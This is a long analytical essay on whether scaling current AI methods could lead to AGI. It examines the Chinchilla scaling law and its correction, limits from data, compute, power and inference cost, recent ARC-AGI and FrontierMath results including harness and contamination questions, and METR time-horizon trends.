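L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. Each of the three terms stands for a different source of error:

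- **E** is the error that no model can avoid. After "She ordered a cup of", nobody can be sure whether "tea" or "coffee" comes next.
- **A/N^a** is the error that comes from having too few parameters. It shrinks as the model grows.
- **B/D^b** is the error that comes from too little training data. It shrinks as the model reads more.

Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Because the exponents are small, error falls slowly. Halving the second term takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about twelve times as much data.

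Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With those numbers, the parameter term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so L is about 1.94. Making both the model and its training data ten times larger would take about 100 times as much computing, since the amount of computing is roughly proportional to N times D. The two terms would fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and L would fall to about 1.81.

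A loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 14%. At 1.81 the figure is about 16%, and a perfect model would reach only 18%. Using 100 times as much compute therefore raises the probability by about two percentage points, but it also roughly halves the avoidable part of the loss, from 0.25 to 0.12.

DeepMind's published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a graph. They noticed that estimates as precise as the original ones would have required about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had done fewer than 500. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the error arose because the fitting software had stopped too early. DeepMind had also rounded one exponent too much.

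| Constants from | Lowest possible loss | Chinchilla | 10 times both (100 times the compute) | 100 times both (10,000 times the compute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The correction makes the law look more reliable in one way. The original constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla used 20 and two other methods in the same paper gave about the same. The corrected constants also give about 20, but they raise the floor on error, which leaves less for further scaling to remove.

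The right-hand columns are extrapolations. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the runs that later researchers recovered go up to about 16 billion parameters and 318 billion tokens. Even the hundredfold increase in compute involves more than 40 times as many parameters and tokens as that. Other formulas can fit the same kind of data. In *Skaling* (2026), a newer formula predicted runs far from the fitted data about as well as Chinchilla's did when fitted to a full set of results, and with about a sixth of the error when fitted to a more restricted set.

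### Why both sides cite the same curve

Optimists point out that models have kept improving predictably as computing power has increased. In its GPT-4 report, which Patel quotes, OpenAI says it predicted the model's final performance from smaller runs, some of which used 10,000 times less computing power. Such predictability is unusual for a technology, and it gives companies a reason to spend billions on a model before they know what it can do.

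Chinchilla is also a good example of an ordinary improvement, because it outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher without any new discovery about intelligence. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had fitted an earlier scaling law and advised developers to spend most of any extra computing on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow together. Chinchilla used the same amount of computing as Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. By the formula, this lowers the loss from 1.99 to 1.94. On MMLU, a test with exam questions from many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, over seven points higher than Gopher.

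Sceptics cite the curve because each equal gain requires a multiple of the compute needed for the last. With the original constants, the first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.12 and the second by only 0.06. After the first increase, the remaining avoidable error is too small for any amount of scaling to lower the loss by another 0.13.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shows that a model can disappoint people and still fit the scaling curve. It came out in early 2025 and did only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark, as Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who has long studied the weaknesses of language models, noted in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025). The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that its pretraining used perhaps 15 times as much compute as GPT-4's. By Chinchilla's formula, that increase would remove only about a third of the avoidable error.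 People who expected a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took 100 times as much compute, were expecting more than the scaling law predicted.

A bigger problem is that the loss does not predict which abilities a model will have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses "emergent abilities", which small models show little sign of and larger ones have, and "inverse scaling", where performance on certain tasks gets worse with size. An AI system could also get better on average and remain unreliable. Econlib describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which scaling raises average quality but leaves surprising failures on tasks that look almost identical to ones the system does well.

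This uncertainty can mislead pessimists too. In Patel's 2023 essay, written as a debate, the sceptic used scaling curves to estimate that a model would need 10^35 training operations to write a scientific paper reliably. *Slowdown After 2028* projected that the largest computing site of 2026 could pretrain a model with about 4 × 10^27 operations, roughly 25 million times fewer. Yet the best models of 2026 can already solve extremely hard mathematics problems. Solving problems is not the same as writing papers, but the estimate now looks far too high.

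### Abilities nobody trained for directly

The second step of the argument, which the formula doesn't cover, is that language models trained to predict text also became able to translate, write programs and explain jokes. The believer who debates the sceptic in Patel's essay is struck that training on computer code makes models better at reasoning in ordinary language. Apparently they learned something general about reasoning that applies to both kinds of text.

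Carlini admits that he underestimated language models. Until about 2021 he thought of them as fun toys, and he was fairly sure that next-token prediction could never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs or give a model any internal picture of the world. He has since collected other supposed limits that models have at least partly passed. One was that a model could never do better than its training data, but models trained on weak players' chess games played better than any of those games. Another was that a model could take only a fixed number of reasoning steps, which a written chain of thought gets around.

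He compares the usual objection to saying that taller towers and hot-air balloons get closer to the moon but will never reach it. Physics explains why they can't, but nobody has found a comparable law for language models. He therefore asks sceptics to name in advance a limit that would change their minds if models crossed it.

That is a reasonable request, but failed predictions show only that those particular limits didn't hold, not that no limit exists. Carlini agrees, and he still believes that something fundamental will stop language models from improving exponentially, though he admits he has no idea what it will be. Some of his examples also depended on reasoning models, which may have been a small breakthrough. The record is better evidence that developers can extend current methods than that the methods of 2021 were already enough.

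### Do the remaining gaps look like engineering?

Reasoning is the best precedent for the third step. In Patel's 2023 debate, the sceptic complained that nobody had used reinforcement learning to improve a language model's underlying abilities. The believer replied that the technique was only just becoming practical, because a model has to succeed occasionally before training can reward its successes. If a model solves one problem in a hundred, rewarding those solutions might raise the rate to ten and then ninety, and developers could then move on to harder problems.

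Carlini describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to an existing language model. He sees little fundamental difference between this and how AlphaZero learned board games. The technique was old, but it started to work once the underlying language model was good enough.

Optimists expect other gaps to close in the same way. For continual learning, they have in mind some combination of notes, longer contexts and regular retraining. But the R1 recipe needs a model that sometimes succeeds and an easy way to recognise success. Fixing a bug meets both conditions, while running a company for a year or running an election campaign meets neither. The third step is therefore strong for work that a computer can check and much weaker for other work.

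Engineering could also speed up if AI does more of it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. Globaia reports that METR concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speedup in October.

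This supports the view that ordinary improvements are enough, since it suggests that they can come faster even when compute does not grow faster. It is weaker evidence about breakthroughs, because METR found that AI mostly helped human researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. The measurement also covers well-specified tasks, where current methods already work best.

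### Is there enough text?

If models and data have to grow together, finding enough text becomes a problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, concluded in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, would probably be feasible by 2030. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would need a model with about 40 trillion parameters and 800 trillion tokens of data. Patel estimates that current leading models use tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

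Patel's sceptic warned that people misjudge shortages like this. He thought developers had 100,000 times too little data, and that a few one-off tricks that each double its value would barely help. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, expects the supply of text to be a problem at the scale of 2026 and a much bigger one by 2028 to 2030. It adds that the scaling law could remain true even if developers no longer have enough data to use it.

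Developers have several ways to stretch the supply of training data. They can train a model on the same text more than once, as DeepMind did when it trained Chinchilla on more than three passes through Wikipedia. Besiroglu and colleagues mention research in which better data lowered the best ratio of tokens to parameters, so careful selection helps too. Developers can also add images and video or have models generate training data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in 2023 that he did not expect data to be a blocker, though he would not go into detail.

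Reinforcement learning has since become the most convincing answer to the shortage of text, because a model that attempts a million coding problems produces its own training material. But this again works best where a program can check the result, so the shortage probably won't stop progress in mathematics and programming. It could matter more for abilities that models learn mainly from reading.

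### Chips, power and money

The physical resources look easier to find, at least until 2030. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI argues that investment, computing, data, hardware and energy use can all keep growing at their recent exponential rates until then. It expects AI to attract hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and require gigawatts of power. Epoch discloses in its summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, that Google DeepMind commissioned the report, but the conclusions are Epoch's own.

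The 2024 study's figure of 2 × 10^29 operations also still looks achievable by 2030. If the largest site of 2026 can manage about 4 × 10^27, reaching that figure would take a 50-fold increase, or growth of about 2.7 times a year. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the largest training systems have recently grown about 3.55 times a year, so growth could slow somewhat and still meet the target.

Power and chips are the most likely bottlenecks, according to The Decoder's report on the same study. In a text reproduced on Longterm Wiki, Epoch and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, forecast that the largest single training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. So far construction has kept up. Epoch found in *AI energy use* that the power capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since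 mid-2024.

But bigger sites take longer to build. xAI completed its Colossus cluster in 122 days, but *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, also from Epoch, gives one to three years as typical for a very large data centre and four to five for Meta's Hyperion site. With such delays, a company has to order its next data centre before it knows how much the last one helped. Investors who want to see results first will slow scaling down.

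The money for scaling depends on whether AI keeps selling. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in three months. The companies can also grow without waiting for more chips to be built, because they do not yet use most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch argues in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that once they do, further scaling at this pace would require an economic transformation.

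Carlini cites the American space programme as a warning. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in its first three years and fourfold in the next four, so anyone extrapolating in the mid-1960s could reasonably have expected a moon base. Then the share halved within about five years and never recovered. But the moon landings made no money, while AI companies already earn a lot, so the comparison works better as a reminder that growth can end for financial reasons even when the technology still works.

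So the fourth step is fairly strong until about 2030 and much weaker after that. The resources probably exist if current methods need only a few more years of rapid scaling, but probably not if they need to be scaled up by another factor of a million.

### Are the gains too expensive to use?

Much recent progress has come from reasoning models. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly because it lets a model make good use of much longer chains of thought. He thinks this kind of progress has a hidden cost, because a company can spread the one-off cost of training over all its users, but somebody has to pay for a longer chain of thought every time the model produces one.

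His main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. They show o1's scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with about 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much. Results from o3, the next model, were roughly consistent with this.

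Reinforcement learning was nevertheless cheap to scale up at first because developers had been doing so little of it. In Ord's rough numbers, doing ten times more might raise the total cost of training only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. But once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. A chart from xAI suggested that the two costs were already equal for its Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would now take a million times more training compute, and five years of the world's entire electricity production. Developers could then afford to scale only how long models think, and he doubts that longer thinking makes a model more intelligent.

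In its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely through longer outputs and that new abilities can be expensive to use, but expects the expense to be temporary. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold in those eight months. Overall, Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

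Epoch also doubts the factor of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its graphs, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few unlabelled points. Better algorithms can also change those slopes. In one set of smaller experiments, scores rose more than twice as steeply with a newer reinforcement learning method as with an older one.

Ord and Epoch can both be right because they are partly answering different questions. Ord asks what it costs to reach a new level of ability, while Epoch asks what the same level costs a year or two later. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found some support for each. Much of the progress on benchmarks had required more expensive models, but the price of any given score had fallen remarkably fast.

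Epoch acknowledges that its estimate may overstate how fast costs are falling. Cheap models often learn by imitating the outputs of expensive ones, and they tend to do better on benchmarks than in messier work. If costs do fall tenfold a year, developers could use ten times as much inference for each task every year without charging more, but prices would still rise if they needed a hundredfold increase each year.

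Rising prices might not matter if the work is valuable enough. A commenter in *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* finds it implausible that a task which takes a person twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. If it were, more than doubling the cost to do it would never be worthwhile. But companies often pay more per hour for someone who can handle a whole project than for several people who can each handle a piece.

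There must also be enough chips to run the models. Epoch estimates in *The finances of AI* that the memory manufacturers ship through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million copies of a frontier model at once. But *Is a compute crunch coming?*, another Epoch analysis, predicts that compute for long agentic tasks will soon be short, that the best models will become more expensive, and that people will move to smaller ones for everyday use.

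None of this would prevent scaling from producing AGI, provided a developer could afford to run the first system. It would mean the first AGI might cost more than the people it could replace, and that only a few organisations could use it much for a year or two. Ord's stronger claim, that developers have nearly lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, would be a real obstacle if true, but it rests mostly on graphs from 2024 and 2025. METR found that Anthropic's progress has since sped up without faster growth in training compute, which suggests that developers still had other ways to improve their models.

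## What happened to the tests that were said to need a new idea?

Carlini asked sceptics to name in advance a limit that would change their minds. The AI researcher François Chollet came close in 2019, when he published a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. He designed them so that memorising huge amounts of text would not help, and language models did very badly on them for about five years. ARC Prize, the nonprofit he co-founded to run the tests, says on its website, "New ideas still needed."

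Models now score above 90% on the first two versions of the test. One model has done the same on the third, but only with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, followed by a grid whose partner is missing. The solver has to work out the rule from the pairs and draw the missing grid. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green outlines on a black background. In the second, yellow fills every area that an outline completely encloses, while outlines with a gap stay empty. People usually see the rule quickly. The puzzle requires only basic ideas like "inside" and "outside", not language or factual knowledge. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can learn the answers in advance.

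GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, OpenAI had trained the model on the public practice puzzles, and the o3 it later released was a different version. Even so, Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating (quoted in Willison, 2024).

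ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. People take about five minutes on one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for the originals. o3 scored about 3% in May 2025. By the end of the year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 31%, and the company Poetiq raised that to 54% with software that made the model check and revise its answers. The software also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%, according to ARC Prize. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% the same month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

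Chollet, Knoop and colleagues had partly expected this. In January 2026, they wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* that engineering was now the main obstacle to high accuracy on the first two versions, but they thought that solving the puzzles as efficiently as people do would still take new ideas.

Chollet and colleagues also suspected that models had an unfair advantage. The test presents colours as numbers, and ARC Prize's prompt doesn't include a key to them. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, the code that ARC puzzles use. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. A developer could go further by having a model generate millions of similar puzzles, checking the solutions automatically and training on the correct ones. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether any company had done this on purpose, or how much it had raised the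 scores.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few controls, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a typical successful human tester. For each level, the formula is roughly:

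score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 20, the model gets 25%. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. A model therefore scores badly if it finds the solution by trying everything.

The best model on ARC-AGI-3 at its release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that humans "can solve 100% of the environments". The 100% means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. An average person would score far lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

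The models' mistakes closely resembled the weaknesses that critics of current methods describe. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models often saw what an action did without working out the general rule. They also mistook new games for ones they knew from training, and sometimes beat a level without learning anything they could use on the next one. In spring 2026, a sceptic could reasonably have cited these mistakes as evidence that models needed a better way to build world models.

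But scores rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Scores had stayed low for five years on ARC-AGI-1 and for about 16 months on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize designs each version around things that current models do badly, so a low score at launch is weak evidence about whether models need a new idea, and how long the score stays low is better evidence.

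### How one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

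OpenAI had explained the reason in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. Once the record got too long, the harness deleted the oldest parts. A chess player would have similar trouble if she forgot her plan after every move and had to work it out again from the list of moves.

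OpenAI changed one setting to keep the model's reasoning and another to summarise old material instead of deleting it. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as much text.

Some harnesses contain a lot of human help. In its early tests, ARC Prize found that Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with a harness containing strategies from researchers who had studied other public games. On another game it scored 0% either way. OpenAI's settings contain no strategies for the games and are available to any customer. Chollet says in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that general settings of this kind are fair, while software made for the test is not. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a warning that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt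 optimisation, but the difference between these two scores comes mainly from memory.

The Standard harness gives the fairest comparison between models, and the jump from 7.8% to 62.7% on it is already enormous. Many news reports instead compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, and TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this. But the 99.9% score is a better guide to what Astra can do in practice, because people normally use it with its memory intact.

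Astra learned the rules of each game with its weights frozen, just by keeping track of what it had seen and thought. In the argument about continual learning, this supports the people who expect notes and long contexts to replace some learning on the job. But ARC Prize designed each game so that a person could finish it in about 20 minutes, which is much shorter than six months in an office.

Astra's efficiency was more surprising, because ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. But its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they finished.

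### FrontierMath

Tier 4, the hardest section of FrontierMath, started with 50 research-level problems that professional mathematicians wrote for the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a single problem can take an expert weeks. The problems have definite answers that a program can check.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro then reached 13%, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro later raised the record from 19% to 31%. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, and Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

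Part of the last jump comes from a change to the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If all 19 had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the original set. The old and new scores are therefore not directly comparable, although the corrections alone could not have produced a score of 97.6%.

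OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has the answers to many of the problems, so people have wondered whether its models get an unfair advantage. The available evidence suggests they don't, at least for the earlier models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not. GPT-5.2 Pro showed the same pattern. With so few problems, the difference could be chance, but a model that had learned the answers should have done better on the problems OpenAI had.

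### What produced the gains?

The improvement on ARC-AGI-1 has the clearest explanation. Five years of larger models had barely raised the score, but reasoning models raised it almost at once. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that language models that don't reason before answering still scored poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. So Chollet appears to have been right that more pretraining would not be enough. Whether reasoning models were a breakthrough is debatable, but they are the best candidate for a new idea in these results.

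Inference compute also helped. Using 172 times as much raised o3's score by about 12 points. Chollet and colleagues mention an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on it. But more attempts by the same model eventually stop helping. When GPT-5 was new, Epoch AI ran it 32 times on FrontierMath, and those runs solved only one problem that other models' runs had not (*Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). The later gains probably required better models as well as more thinking time.

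The reason the models improved is less clear. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't name a particular discovery. Both FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 suit reinforcement learning because a program can easily check whether a model has answered correctly or won a game.

Chollet and colleagues had suggested that AGI would require, among other things, a way to separate knowledge from reasoning. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't mention one. It does report that when Astra was given a new game, it wrote itself a compact set of symbols for the objects, rules and planned moves, and used them to predict what would happen. Critics of language models had wanted to build in something like this. In these small games, at least, Astra produced both the kind of symbols Marcus wants and something like a world model, without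 being given the notation.

The gains after 2024 look like ordinary improvements to reasoning models, judging from what is public. But AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so one may have found a new idea and not published it.

### Why the scores may mislead

Companies work hard on any test that gets attention. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder reports some evidence for this from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning would expect these results from training on that type of game, though they cannot show what data Anthropic used.

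ARC Prize tries to prevent this by making its private games quite different from the public ones. That makes memorising particular games useless, but general practice with puzzle games could still help.

Astra's improvement also looked smaller on an index of many tests by the company Artificial Analysis. TNW reports that Astra initially scored 61, the same as the model it replaced. Artificial Analysis changed the index within days, and Astra then shared first place, so the early comparison may reflect the index as much as the model.

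Some tests are faulty. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real software bugs and runs automatic tests on the result. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September. Seeing the answers in training raises models' scores, but rejecting correct solutions lowers them, so sceptics can't assume that fixing a benchmark will lower scores.

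A more serious objection is that all these tests are short and have answers that a computer can check. ARC Prize itself says the games are too simple and predictable to represent the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. In mathematics, Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave models 68 problems that were unsolved as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved about two of them (3%), which shows how much harder research can be than solving problems with known answers. But no human mathematician had solved them either, so failing the rest does not put Astra below the level of a skilled human.

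### How earlier predictions turned out

Gary Marcus has made some of the best-known predictions about the limits of scaling. He also collects several predictions by optimists in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025). He is not a neutral judge of them, but they are specific enough to check alongside his own and ARC Prize's.

| Who and when | What they predicted | What happened |
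|---|---|---|
| Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, May 2022 | "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" | Wrong if he meant pretraining alone. ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed low until reasoning models arrived. |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI would probably be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. | Wrong. In March 2026 the best model scored 0.50% on games that members of the public could finish. |
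| Gary Marcus, February 2025 | Giving models more time to reason would help with some problems but probably wouldn't rescue generative AI. The industry could soon face a major correction. | Mostly wrong so far. Reasoning models made large gains on several tests, and OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in the year to August 2026. |
| Chollet and colleagues, January 2026 | Engineering was the main obstacle to high accuracy on ARC-AGI-2. | Right, by July 2026. |
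| ARC Prize, before March 2026 | AI would need more actions than people in unfamiliar games. | Wrong for Astra with the Provider Adapter, in September 2026. |

Marcus was more accurate about where the gains would be. He said that reasoning models would do well in mathematics and coding but struggle with the open-ended real world. His prediction about mathematics and coding has held up well. Whether the models will keep struggling with the real world is still the main point in dispute, and none of these tests can settle it.

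The position of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is harder to classify. In January 2025 he said that his company knew how to build AGI "as it's usually understood". About 14 months later, he said he would bet that researchers could still find a new architecture as big an improvement as the transformer had been. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as an admission that AGI needs a breakthrough. But in the quoted remarks, Altman says only that a better architecture probably exists. Someone can believe that and still expect current methods to reach AGI first.

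Marcus also says scaling would not lead to AGI "and it hasn't". That will remain true until somebody builds AGI, so we can't use it to judge whether current methods will get there. Chollet proposed a more useful test in December 2024. He said AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is already working on ARC-AGI-4, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. If ARC Prize can still create such tasks, Astra is not AGI by Chollet's standard. But models could again learn to solve them without a new idea.

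## What do measured trends predict, and what do they assume about new ideas?

A single test stops being informative once models can solve it, as they now can with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Forecasters therefore prefer measures that combine many tasks and cover several years of models. Two of the best known are METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Both have risen fairly steadily, and people often extend these trends to estimate when AGI will arrive, which involves an assumption about new ideas.

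### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts, or an expert's estimate if METR has no reliable times.
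2. A model attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and k controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, then p is one half.

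The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works. A model usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person does. It may fail at many tasks shorter than its horizon. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about two hours, the model always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models. The o1 figure comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

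| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55) |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. More recent estimates of the doubling time are mostly around four months, though after updating its tasks in January, METR (2026) estimated 89 days for the period since 2024.

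### From twelve hours to a working month

Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings longer. If the horizon doubles every four months, a model would reach 167 hours in about 15 months, in spring 2027. If it doubles every seven months, that would take about 27 months, until spring 2028.

This calculation shows how sensitive the answer is to the doubling time, and it is not a forecast. The uncertainty about Opus 4.6 matters even more:

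| Opus 4.6's true horizon | Doublings needed | Months at 4 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.1 | 20 | 35 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 15 | 27 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 5 | 9 |

The shortest and longest answers are two and a half years apart, although they all use METR's own estimates.

It is also unclear what a horizon of a month would mean. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves collaboration. None of the tasks has a model go back and forth with a person, so METR can't say whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need a manager's feedback.

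### The trend already includes new ideas

Suppose a drug company's sales have doubled every four years for decades because it kept launching successful new drugs. Someone who expects that trend to continue is assuming that the company will keep launching them. The trend doesn't show that the company's existing drugs would be enough to sustain the growth.

METR's trend is similar. Since it starts in 2019, developers have had time to add training on human ratings, tools, long chains of reasoning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Extending the trend therefore assumes that developers will keep finding new ideas at about the same rate. A person who thinks AGI requires a breakthrough can accept the extrapolation and expect somebody to find the breakthrough in time. So even if the trend continues for years, that alone cannot show that scaling is enough.

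#### How much the last big idea added

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a rough idea of how much reasoning models contributed. It combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks into one score. No model has results on every benchmark, and old benchmarks are too easy for new models. Epoch AI therefore estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, using benchmarks that some models share to compare others that have none in common. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

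The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI, which warns that data from before 2023 are very uncertain. Another Epoch AI analysis starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among models without reasoning has risen by 6 points a year.

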